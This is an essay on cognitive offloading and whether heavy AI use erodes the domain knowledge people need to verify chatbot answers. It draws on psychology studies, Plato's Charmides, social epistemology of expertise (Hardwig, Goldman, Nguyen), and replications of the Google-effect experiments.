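# Cognitive Offloading and the Knowledge Needed to Check AI Answers

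## What cognitive offloading is, and why it might weaken our ability to check AI

Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work that a task demands. A shopper writes a list instead of remembering what to buy, a diner works out the tip on a phone, and a driver follows satellite navigation instead of planning a route. The usual definition, from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), is the use of "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" so that it takes less mental work. This also covers tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, but writing about AI mostly concerns the narrower case, in which something outside the person does part of the work.

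Offloading usually helps. Working memory, which holds a small amount of information while people use it, fills up quickly, and according to *Offloading items from memory*, people reliably do better on memory tasks when they are allowed to write things down. But offloading can cause errors when the aid is wrong. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) let people save information they would need later, then secretly altered it. Participants rarely noticed, and when an item had been added, they often later remembered it as genuine. A plausible reason is that they had relied on the saved copy and so remembered little to compare it with.

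A chatbot can take over more of a person's thinking than earlier tools could. A shopping list returns only what its owner wrote on it. A calculator does more, but the user must still know which sum to do, and the answer is almost never wrong. Satellite navigation chooses the route, and the driver usually soon finds out whether it led to the right address. A chatbot answers typed questions using a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text), and it can handle the whole process from finding facts to giving advice. Someone who asks it whether two medicines are safe together gets the fact, the reasoning behind it and a finished paragraph of advice that could go straight to a patient. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) calls this kind of work "epistemic labor": explaining, pulling evidence together, weighing alternatives and recommending what to do. Risko told Time (2026) that AI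 is beginning to "creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

People have had this kind of worry before, and it has a poor record. When calculators entered schools in the 1960s, critics feared for pupils' basic mathematics. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) judges those fears unfounded, because schools protected the core skills and moved their emphasis to higher-order reasoning. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* gives a more general reason for calm, taken from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers: a mind has always included the tools that help it think, from notches on bone onwards, and it works well that way. The trouble with the calculator comparison is that schools had somewhere to go. They could give up some long division and teach more interpretation and judgement, which are the very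 things that chatbots now offer to do. (Whether people can hand over the facts and keep the judgement is a question of its own.)

### The argument in four premises

Companies and policymakers mostly meet the risk of wrong output with an instruction to the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to industry guidelines, policy recommendations and on-screen messages that tell people to review, audit or double-check. The three researchers think that extended use of AI wears down the very abilities that such checking requires. One can set out the reasoning, which other writers give in other words, as four premises:

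1. AI answers are sometimes wrong in ways that their form does not reveal.
2. Finding such errors takes domain knowledge, meaning facts, concepts and practised skill in a particular field, held in a person's own memory.
3. People build and keep domain knowledge by doing the work of the field.
4. Offloading removes that work.

If all four hold, people who offload heavily in a field lose the means to check AI answers in it, or never acquire them. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer" and trace the idea to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills fade, leaving the operator least prepared when it matters most. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the same worry among staff at the company, which makes the Claude models. It calls the problem the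 "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that overusing it may erode.

The claim about hidden errors is the easiest to accept. Language models produce hallucinations, which are inaccurate or invented statements phrased as confidently as accurate ones. An example is a court case that never took place, given a believable name and date. Readers can't detect these errors from the grammar, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Better models make fewer such errors, but someone who meets one error in two hundred answers gets little practice at catching them and has a decent reason to stop looking.

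The claim that finding errors takes domain knowledge covers two tasks, verification and judgement. Verification is finding out whether an answer is right, not just plausible. A pharmacist verifies the answer about the two medicines from what she knows, or from a reference work she knows how to read. Judgement is deciding whether an answer is sound, relevant and complete enough to act on. The pharmacist might notice that the answer, though it contains nothing false, ignores this patient's kidney disease. One of Anthropic's security engineers gave a similar example from programming, in which Claude proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way". A talented junior might suggest such a solution, and only an experienced engineer would recognise the danger.

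Having some knowledge is clearly not enough to catch AI errors. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, mention a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. Experts miss errors too, and Mitchell and colleagues think this happens especially just outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses AI to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Both observations are consistent with the premise, which claims only that knowledge is necessary for checking. The exceptions are tasks where a good result is obvious. Anyone can see whether a web page loads, for example, and Anthropic's engineers like to delegate work that takes much less effort to check than to create. The premise should therefore cover only answers whose faults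 stay hidden or are discovered too late.

That leaves practice. An engineer at Anthropic described what goes missing when Claude finds a bug at once: a person who hunts for it by hand reads a good deal of code that has nothing to do with the bug, and all the while is "building a model of how the system works". Some colleagues were unworried. One admitted to losing skills as a software engineer but said they could come back if the need arose, and another doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was before AI. A third saw the difficulty with this. The skills matter less for doing the job alone than for using AI safely, and that need remains however much of the coding AI takes over. (Anthropic interviewed 53 of its own employees, not anonymously, in August 2025, so these are opinions and measure nobody's skill.)

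A stronger reason for doubt is that reviewing code may itself maintain the knowledge that reviewing requires. One employee estimated that at least 70% of their job had become reviewing and revising code. The argument assumes that this work doesn't maintain the knowledge, or doesn't maintain it well enough, and that seems to be the assumption most in need of evidence.

Different cases test different parts of the argument. Experiments with tools rigged to give wrong answers show whether people notice errors that look like good answers. Plato's question of whether a layman can tell a doctor from a quack, comparisons between people who know a subject and people who don't, and computer-checked mathematical proofs all bear on whether finding errors takes domain knowledge. Doctors who go back to working without AI, and programmers who learn a new library (a package of ready-made code) with its help,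 show how far people need to do the work themselves to keep or build knowledge. Classrooms can test whether offloading has to remove that work, by giving some pupils a chatbot that hands out answers and others one that only gives hints. Laws that require human oversight of AI make the conclusion more important, because they need people competent to oversee it.

### Skills that fade, and capacities that may not

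*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, including Risko, 2026), a short article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. Talk of AI making people stupid conflates the two. Skills are learned behaviours that rely on relevant knowledge and serve a particular task, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention (attending to one thing and ignoring the rest), are general capacities that underlie all such tasks.

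People acquire and keep skills through practice, so Cash and colleagues expect that handing the practice to AI will "almost certainly compromise skill acquisition" and may let existing skills decay. They see a similar pattern for knowledge. People who can save material to a computer while learning it are less likely to recall it later, apparently in part because they put less effort into learning it.

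Cash and colleagues are much less worried about the basic abilities. Their main evidence is that these abilities appear "stubbornly resistant" to change. People who train on a memory task get better at that task and at little else. This is suggestive, but it comes from attempts to improve abilities, and an ability that is hard to improve could still be easier to weaken. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to shift basic abilities modestly, and they leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

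The four premises of the argument about checking do not depend on whether AI weakens basic abilities such as working memory and attention, though such damage would make matters worse. Even if AI left these abilities unchanged, a pharmacist who had forgotten which medicines interact, or had never learned it, could not tell that a chatbot's reassuring paragraph was wrong, however closely she read it. She would lack learned knowledge specific to her field, which is the kind that Cash and colleagues expect to suffer.

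Medical educators have names for the ways learning with AI can go wrong, and Abdulnour and colleagues list three. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as when a radiologist gets worse at reading scans after years of using software that marks suspicious spots. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training, as might happen to a junior radiologist who has had that software since the first day. Mis-skilling is learning the tool's mistakes as if they were correct practice. Never-skilling may be more serious than deskilling for checking AI, because the older radiologist at least remembers what careful reading was like and could perhaps regain the skill through a refresher course (Cash and colleagues list this among the open questions), while the younger one never had it. A senior engineer at Anthropic made a similar point, saying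 that he could use AI safely because he had learned to program "the hard way" and that early in a career it would take deliberate effort to keep growing.

To detect any of this, researchers have to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the tool. Scores with the tool can mislead. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that a person and a system together may do better while the person alone gets worse. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis of several studies that found roughly this pattern: people did better while they had generative AI, but showed no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access.

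Surveys are weaker evidence. Michael Gerlich's much-cited study found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. But it surveyed people only once and relied on their own reports of how much they used AI, so it cannot show that the tools caused the difference, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. People who already thought less critically may have used AI more.

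How much practice a person loses also depends on what they ask for. A student with a mathematics problem can submit the chatbot's answer, study its solution, ask it to explain, or ask only for a hint, and Cash and colleagues expect different effects in each case. In the experiment behind *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), the assistant gave a complete solution only when a learner explicitly requested one, and fewer than 40% of those who had the AI without added feedback ever did. Access to AI therefore doesn't by itself remove the work, though it makes the work easy to skip. Learners in the experiment who enjoyed effortful thinking less and felt less confident were the most inclined to ask for complete solutions.

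### Unable to check, or not bothering

Someone who passes on a wrong AI answer may have been unable to see the error or may not have looked for it. The two failures are hard to tell apart from outside, and both count as overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. For example, a nurse who gives the wrong dose because the system recommended it has over-relied. (*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for excessive dependence on AI.) Underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice, as when a nurse overrides a correct dose on a hunch.

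Several of the best-known terms describe people who could have caught an error but didn't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a driver passes a "road closed" sign because the navigation system directs them straight on. Cognitive surrender, a term from the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, as when a student pastes in a reply and then defends it as a personal view. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long series of steps and repeatedly stop to ask for permission. After enough requests, users stop reading what they approve. An engineer at Anthropic compared his use of Claude's coding tool to following Google Maps on his daily commute, a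 route he presumably knew, because he trusted that it had considered all the options.

In principle, an experimenter could separate the two failures by telling people that the answer contains an error, giving them plenty of time and paying them to find it. People who find the error were already able to check, and need time, a reason to care or an interface that makes them stop and think. People who still miss it need to learn the subject, and a warning label will not teach them. Only this second group's failure supports the argument from lost knowledge, so a study in which users accept bad answers does not by itself show that they have lost, or never had, the ability to check.

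In practice, each failure makes the other worse. Checking takes more effort for people who know less, and a review cited in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* links high verification demands to greater susceptibility to automation bias. A person who skips a check then misses practice that would have made the next one easier. Cottingham (2026) also reports a "calibration deficit" among medical trainees, which means not knowing when to trust an output and when to verify it. Such a trainee may be willing to check but spend the effort on answers that don't need it. Telling anyone in that position to be more sceptical does little to help. Because they can't tell which answers to reject, they will throw out good ones along with the bad, replacing some of their overreliance with underreliance.

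## Can a layperson tell a doctor from a quack?

The idea that people must know a subject before they can check what others say about it goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides* (in W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1927). In this dialogue Socrates and an Athenian named Critias try to define temperance, a virtue close to self-knowledge. Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what one knows and does not know. People who had it would do only what they understood and hand everything else to someone who understood it. Socrates doubts that such knowledge could pick out the right person. His example is medicine, and the argument (at about 170–171 in the standard numbering of Plato's pages) runs roughly as follows:

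1. Each science has its own subject. The subject of medicine is health and disease.
2. Someone who has only the science of science knows none of these subjects. He could tell at most that another man knows something, and could not tell what.
3. To find out whether a man is a doctor, one has to examine him on cases of health and disease.
4. That means finding out whether what he says about those cases is true and whether what he does is right.
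5. Nobody can find out either of these things without knowing medicine.
6. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a man who pretends to be one, or who wrongly thinks he is one.

Critias accepts all of this. Earlier in the dialogue he had passed Socrates off to the young Charmides as a doctor, and by this argument he could not have known whether that was true.

Socrates is attacking a definition here, and he soon wonders whether the whole inquiry has been worthless, so the passage is weak evidence that Plato thought patients choose their doctors blindly. Socrates also concedes that someone with the science of science might "probe more surely" what other people know, but only in subjects he has learnt himself. People now hope for much the same benefit from critical thinking. On this view, it mainly helps people who already know medicine to check what a doctor knows.

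The weak point is the fourth step, which allows only one kind of test. The examiner has to judge whether the doctor's words and acts are correct. Socrates leaves out whether the patients get better and what other doctors think of the man, which is what most patients go by.

### Trusting people whose reasons one cannot follow

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, accepts much of this pessimism but argues that people can live with it. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, and he has evidence for neither. A layperson may be unable to do, judge or even understand the research behind such a belief. Hardwig thinks the belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. In his view, the layperson's reasons are evidence about the expert, not for the claim itself. (Almassi,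 in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the idea that such a layperson has no evidence.) Hardwig even says a patient should not read up on an illness and then make his own diagnosis.

On finding the expert, though, Hardwig is close to Socrates. By asking the right questions he might unmask a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". If he suspected his own doctor of incompetence, he would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. He could ask other doctors, but then he would be relying on them. Experts also rely on one another within their own fields. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team got a given number in it.

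A chain of trust like this has to end with someone who has the evidence, and for Hardwig an expert is someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. A chatbot's answer about two medicines may draw on the work of pharmacologists who did that. But the model may also have garbled their findings or made something up, so good reasons to trust pharmacologists aren't enough to justify trusting the answer. In *You can't evaluate what you don't understand*, a software engineer who blogs as ssikira adds that people trust experts partly because experts have a reputation to lose, which a chatbot doesn't. This second problem seems less serious. A thermometer has no reputation to lose either, and people trust it because its readings are usually right and they can check that.

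### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks that Hardwig gives the layperson too little credit. He takes up the question of the *Charmides* in a slightly different form. Two people who both claim to be experts disagree, and a novice has to decide which of them to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the two ways of going about this: the novice can try to settle the disputed question or can try to judge the people. The first is unpromising because training gives the experts such an advantage, so Goldman tries the second. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

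- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of their expertise, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman's novice is choosing a person to trust, while a chatbot user has usually made that choice already and wants to know whether a particular answer is right. The user's problem is harder because evidence about a source can show that 97 out of 100 answers are right without showing which three are wrong.

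Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls "esoteric" statements, whose truth only people in the field can assess. A novice might still learn something from how two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quickness and smoothness, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to nearly everything, including a request to argue the opposite, so a novice can learn very little from how it performs in an argument.

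ssikira borrows the idea of "epistemic vigilance" from Dan Sperber and colleagues. On this account, people catch unreliable speakers by noticing grounds for doubt, such as hesitation or inconsistency, and provisionally accept what other speakers say. A fluent answer gives few such grounds, so when a non-expert thinks one looks good, this may mean only that they noticed no reason to doubt it.

A layperson can still check some parts of an argument, such as whether it contradicts itself or whether a column of figures adds up. Failing such a check is strong evidence against an answer, though passing is little evidence in its favor.

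Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement among established experts that the holder has mastered their field's methods and basic facts. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a score on a professional exam, but it deserves less weight than the same score from a person because exam boards design these exams for people. Someone who passes a pharmacy exam has normally also spent months working in a pharmacy under supervision, and is very unlikely to invent a medicine. It is more informative to have specialists grade a model's answers to questions that users really ask.

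A user who relies on such tests is trusting the specialists, as Hardwig describes. ssikira reaches this point through reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can inspect the process. Programmers trust compilers (programs that turn their code into instructions a machine can run) without reading the compilers' own code. A person could trust a chatbot's contracts on the same basis, but someone who knows contract law would first have to establish that the contracts are reliably sound. This seems right, so the premise about domain knowledge is too strong if it requires every user to have such knowledge. Enough people in each field must have it, and they must test the models and publish the results. Even then, the results describe an average for one version of a model.

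**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use that evidence without knowing any oncology. This kind of evidence helps with chatbots in a few cases, such as when someone asks a company's chatbot whether a rival's product is better. But most chatbot errors, such as a wrong dose, probably serve nobody's interests, so the absence of a motive is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

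Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, and it is also the best answer to Socrates. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, outsiders can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something they don't. Similarly, an outsider can't say in advance which repair will fix an air-conditioning system but can see that it is running again. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are very many possible answers, as there are for a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others, including those they trained.

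ssikira claims that any criterion for evaluating a source requires the very ability that the source is supposed to replace. The eclipse shows that this is too strong. (ssikira admits that a software engineer writing about the theory of knowledge is exposed to the same problem.)

A chatbot can have a track record too. Someone who has asked one for fifty spreadsheet formulas has a good idea of how often they work. Goldman says that novices can see a treated system recover "faster than untreated systems do", but this requires a comparison with untreated cases. Most colds clear up by themselves, so a quack who treats them with sugar water will build up an excellent record. A record also covers only the kind of question it came from, so fifty good formulas are weak evidence that the same chatbot will answer tax law questions correctly.

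### When two chatbots agree

The remaining item on Goldman's list is agreement, which matters because asking a second chatbot is an easy way to check the first. Goldman warns about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond his own word.

He makes the point precise with Bayes' rule, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim H by how much likelier the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Suppose that two sources, X and Y, both endorse H. The combined strength of their endorsements is

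P(X endorses H | H) / P(X endorses H | not H) × P(Y endorses H | X does, and H) / P(Y endorses H | X does, and not H)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first fraction is what X contributes alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y always follows X, the second fraction is 1 divided by 1, and Y adds nothing. The same happens if Y follows X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. For Y's agreement to count, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

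An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether two chatbots make independent errors. A user who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false asks a chatbot that endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the chatbot endorses the claim, the user should be 90% confident in it. Endorsement by a second, equally accurate chatbot with entirely independent errors should raise that to almost 99%. But if the second chatbot agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, its agreement should raise the user's confidence only to about 93%.

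Two models that learned from much the same text are like the experts in a case Goldman describes, where neither has influenced the other but a third person has influenced both. How often the models make the same errors should depend on where the errors come from. If thousands of web pages repeat a popular myth or an outdated medical guideline, both models have probably absorbed it, and their agreement shows only that it is widespread. If one model invents a court case, the other is unlikely to invent the same one. So agreement between models ought to be decent evidence that an answer isn't invented, but poor evidence that it isn't a common mistake. This is an inference from how the models learn, and researchers would have to measure the real figure corresponding to the 60% in the example, probably field by field.

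Disagreement between sources is more useful to a layperson than agreement. If a patient who knows no pharmacology asks two chatbots whether two medicines are safe together and gets opposite answers, she can see that at least one is wrong. She won't know which, but she'll know to ask a pharmacist.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that agreement without independence is always worthless and thinks Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. He could be right about a doctor who simply adopts a colleague's diagnosis. She may have chosen that colleague with care, and her choice is then some evidence that the colleague is good. This reasoning probably doesn't extend to two chatbots that agree, since neither chose the other as a guide. Developers make a crude version of such a choice when they filter training text, but the filtering doesn't help if they all leave in the same myths.

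### Fields where results show, and fields where they don't

Judging experts by their results works far better in some fields than in others. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can see whether some of its results succeed. Anyone can test someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. Outsiders can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and therefore its licences. A "subtle" field has no such test. Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof in number theory from "mechanically generated garbage".

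Some subtle fields gain credibility from their links to obvious ones. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see that their reactors and bombs work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, where one must already be something of an expert to recognise another expert. He suggests morality and aesthetics as the most likely examples, and perhaps philosophy.

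Socrates' conclusion therefore holds on cognitive islands but not for bridge-building, since anyone can see whether a bridge stands. Other cases fall in between. Even a bridge that has stood for a year may fail in the first serious flood. Nguyen mentions high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Events eventually tested it, but until then outsiders found it so hard to check that it worked much like an island. He calls this sort of field a cognitive swamp.

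Medicine, Socrates' own example, contains questions of every kind. A patient can tell that her dislocated shoulder is back in place, but not whether a pill to prevent strokes is working, because she probably wouldn't have had a stroke this year anyway. For checking AI, it therefore seems better to sort individual questions than whole fields. The question about the two medicines is subtle for the patient because the harm might take weeks to appear and then look like her original illness.

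The example of the planes also gives less reason to trust AI than it may seem to. Engineers work within a system of licences, reviews and inspections, which is why planes rarely crash, so the safety record is a reason to trust that whole system. A chatbot's calculation of the load on a wing has not gone through that system. If a licensed engineer checks the calculation, the record starts to apply again, but then the reason to trust the calculation is the engineer's competence.

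People with partial knowledge can recognise expertise better than Socrates' all-or-nothing picture suggests. Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless because only novices need them and novices can't recognise them. Nguyen replies that most people seeking advice are somewhere between novice and expert. He imagines an academic adviser who keeps producing arguments that Nguyen would not have thought of but can see are better than his own, and a friend who points out details in a painting that he had missed and then finds important. In both cases he can recognise work that is better than he could have produced, as a user of a very capable AI model would need to do.

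But this only works for people who are roughly on the right track. Nguyen gives the example of racists, who will choose more fanatical racists as their moral advisers and become worse. He calls the result a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it requires only flawed judgement and the lack of any outside test, not laziness or malice. Chatbots could plausibly have the same effect. A bad poet who asks one for twenty revisions and keeps the ones he likes will end up with poems that suit his taste, and no outside test will show him that his taste is the problem.

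### Sounding cleverer at a distance

A popular version of the argument has been circulating among AI users. In *Avoid the AI Expertise Trap*, Miessler (2026) says that the further a topic is from a person's expertise, the smarter an AI system will sound. He advises people to test new systems with a set of deep questions from their own field, where they know the arguments thoroughly.

The newspaper equivalent is the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect", which the novelist Michael Crichton described in a speech in La Jolla, California (Geer's column *For Good Measure* gives the date as 26 April 2002). In Crichton's *Why Speculate?* (2002), a reader opens the paper at an article on a subject he knows well and finds it full of errors. Crichton calls articles that reverse cause and effect "wet streets cause rain" stories. The reader then turns to national or international affairs and forgets what he has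 just learned about the paper. Crichton named the effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it, and joked that the name made himself and the effect sound more important.

Neither Miessler nor Crichton offers any data. Both are describing something that many readers recognise, which is a reason to take it seriously but doesn't show how common or how strong it is. (Experiments that give the same AI answers to experts and novices are a better test, and a later section takes them up.)

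Reliability varies by field, which weakens the other lesson of Crichton's story, that a newspaper that is wrong about physics shouldn't be trusted about foreign affairs. The newspaper may have a poor science desk and an excellent foreign correspondent. A chatbot is a single model, but it was trained on far more text about some subjects than others, and its developers may have worked much harder on programming than on medieval land law.

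The way people choose their questions also distorts the comparison. An expert testing a chatbot in her own field asks hard questions because those interest her. Outside it, she asks beginner's questions, which thousands of textbooks and web pages answer correctly. The chatbot may therefore sound better on unfamiliar subjects partly because it does answer her questions there more accurately. Testing a chatbot in one's own field can also make it seem more reliable elsewhere than it is. A programmer who finds few mistakes in generated code may be working in the field where the model is strongest, and would be wrong to trust its legal advice as much.

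Testing a chatbot in a field the user knows can still teach the user something about its answers in other fields. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot twenty tax questions and finds three wrong answers, all as well written as the other seventeen. She has learned that it can be wrong without sounding wrong, and that she caught the errors only because she knows tax. Both lessons apply to cardiology, so she has reason to stop treating a confident tone as evidence there and to look for someone who has tested the chatbot on heart patients' questions. But she hasn't learned its error rate in cardiology, which could be much lower or higher, so the three errors don't give her a reason to assume that its answers about the heart are false.

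Another limitation of Miessler's test is that it measures a system's quality where the tester needs the system least. The test becomes much more useful when people pool their results. If accountants, cardiologists and land lawyers all publish their findings, each can use the others' as the sort of appraisal that Goldman recommends.

### Judging a meal without being able to cook

The best objection to Socrates is that people competently judge things they could never make. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and a film critic can judge a film without being able to direct one. ssikira, who otherwise sides with Socrates, agrees that producing a solution and evaluating one are entirely different skills. The objection defeats any version of the argument that says a person must be able to write an answer to check it. The premise about domain knowledge requires less, so it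 may survive.

The diner can judge the soup because it is in front of her and only has to suit her own taste. People can judge some AI output the same way. If someone asks for a birthday poem for his sister or a layout for his living room, he is the best judge of the result, and his lack of skill as a poet or designer hardly matters.

A diner can't taste whether her chicken carries salmonella and finds out only the next day, so she benefits from a food inspector who knows what to look for in the kitchen. Many professional answers have similarly hidden flaws. ssikira gives the examples of a contract that both sides happily sign but that fails in court, and software that runs well until an attacker finds the hole in it. According to ssikira, the hardest bugs have always been missing code, such as a check that nobody wrote. To notice this kind of omission, a person has to know what should be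 there.

One can reply that if it works, it works. ssikira accepts this where feedback is fast, failure is cheap and people can undo the consequences, and adds that telling which situation one is in takes expertise too. That is only half true. Anyone can see that a bad restaurant tip costs an evening. The difficulty is with tasks that seem cheap and aren't, like the membership page that a volunteer builds for a small club with a chatbot's help, which works perfectly until someone steals everyone's home address. (There are also tasks, such as certain mathematical proofs, that are much easier to check than to do.)

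Unlike the diner, the film critic isn't a layperson. He has seen thousands of films and can compare a new one with them, so he knows a lot about film even though he can't direct. This supports the premise that judging takes knowledge. But all his practice was in judging, which adds to the doubt about whether people have to do the work themselves to stay competent. Reviewing AI drafts might even be enough to make someone competent in the first place.

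It is hard to tell from critics alone how far this extends. If Nguyen is right about aesthetics, no outside test shows which critics are any good. Football is a better example, because some successful coaches never played professionally, and their teams' results show that they know what they are doing. But they learned by studying matches closely for years and seeing from the results whether they had been right. Someone who approves an AI-written report in thirty seconds and never hears how it turned out gets neither the close study nor the feedback.

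## Looking it up instead of remembering

Even if checking an answer takes knowledge, one can doubt that anyone has to keep that knowledge in their head. People could leave the facts to a machine and keep the judgement for themselves. Albert Einstein gave this idea some prestige in 1921, when an interviewer asked him for the speed of sound and he replied that he didn't carry such things in his mind because he could find them in books. The writer Don Tapscott applied it to schools in 2008, saying that children should know about the Battle of Hastings but needn't memorise its date, 1066, because they can look it up with a click. The psychologist Betsy Sparrow suggested that teachers might come to focus more on understanding and ways of thinking, and less on memorisation.

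The proposal is clearly right for telephone numbers, but it has a problem if judgement depends on the facts people offload. Sparrow's own experiments are the best-known evidence on how memory changes when people expect to be able to look something up.

### The Google effect

In 2011 Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* under the title *Google Effects on Memory*. They started from Wegner's idea of transactive memory, in which couples and teams divide up what they remember. If one partner knows the birthdays and the other the bills, each needs only to know whom to ask. They proposed that the internet had become such a partner.

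In the opening experiment, students answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to indicate the colour of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in memory. People typically take longer to name a word's colour when they are already thinking about its meaning. After hard questions, the students were especially slow with computer words such as "Google", and the researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

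The other three experiments tested memory directly. In one, 60 students typed 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements and half believed it would erase them. Later, those who expected the statements to be erased wrote down more of them from memory. Explicitly asking students to remember the statements made no reliable difference. In the next experiment, students saw a message after each statement saying that the computer had saved it, saved it in a named folder or erased it. They later recognised the erased statements best.

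In the last experiment, the computer put every statement into one of six folders with names like FACTS and DATA. Students remembered about 49% of the folders but only 23% of the statements. This fits the idea that people remember where to find something instead of the thing itself, but the folder test was also easier. The researchers gave a hint when they asked about folders (where did the statement about the ostrich go?), and a guess would be right one time in six. Students had to recall the statements without a hint.

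The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out at the time that the study did not involve the internet, and that writing the trivia in notebooks or telling it to friends might have had similar results. If so, the effect is much older than Google. It is still relevant to checking AI, which depends on how much people remember of what they expect to find again, wherever they expect to find it. A more serious limitation is that the students had no use for the trivia and were tested soon afterwards. The experiments show that people memorize less when they trust that the information is stored elsewhere, but they don't show whether people forget things they already knew.

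### What replicated and what didn't

The experiment with coloured words failed to replicate, which people sometimes describe as a failure of the Google effect itself. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals, and 13 of them held up. They tested the first significant result in each paper, so they repeated the coloured-word experiment but not the three memory experiments. In that test, with 234 participants in all, they found no sign that hard questions make people slower with computer words.

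Camerer and colleagues ran this replication without the original materials. Wegner had died in 2013 and the surviving authors did not respond to requests, so Camerer and colleagues had to write their own software. The surviving authors commented only after seeing the result. They said they had shown a new six-digit number before every word, whereas the replication used one number for a whole block. They also said their paper had misreported the sample as 46 students when it was 69. Camerer and colleagues thought it implausible that the different use of six-digit numbers explained the failure to replicate, but they could not rule it out.

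Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, then repeated the experiment in Berlin, following Sparrow's corrections. He showed a new number before each word, never repeated a word, and replaced computer terms from 2006, such as Altavista and Netscape, with ones like Spotify and WhatsApp. After hard questions, the 89 people in his main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to react to computer words and 825 to react to other words. By his calculation, the data were about five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did. He also noticed that the main published result from 2011 compared only four words (Google and Yahoo with Target and Nike), and that each student saw each word only once per block, which leaves a lot of room for chance. Still, 73% of his participants who answered a question about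 their habits said they would normally look up hard trivia online, so they evidently do rely on the internet, even if hard questions don't automatically make them think of the word "Google".

The memory result has held up better, but with a condition. In *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, Schooler and Storm (2021) again found that people remembered less of what a computer had saved, but only after a practice round had shown them that saving worked. This is sensible, since nobody should rely on a store they have no reason to trust. But if the same thing happens with chatbots, then the more reliable a chatbot has been, the less its users will remember for themselves, and the less they will know that could help them catch its rare mistakes. Risko, Kelly and colleagues saw something similar when people failed to notice that someone had altered their saved lists.

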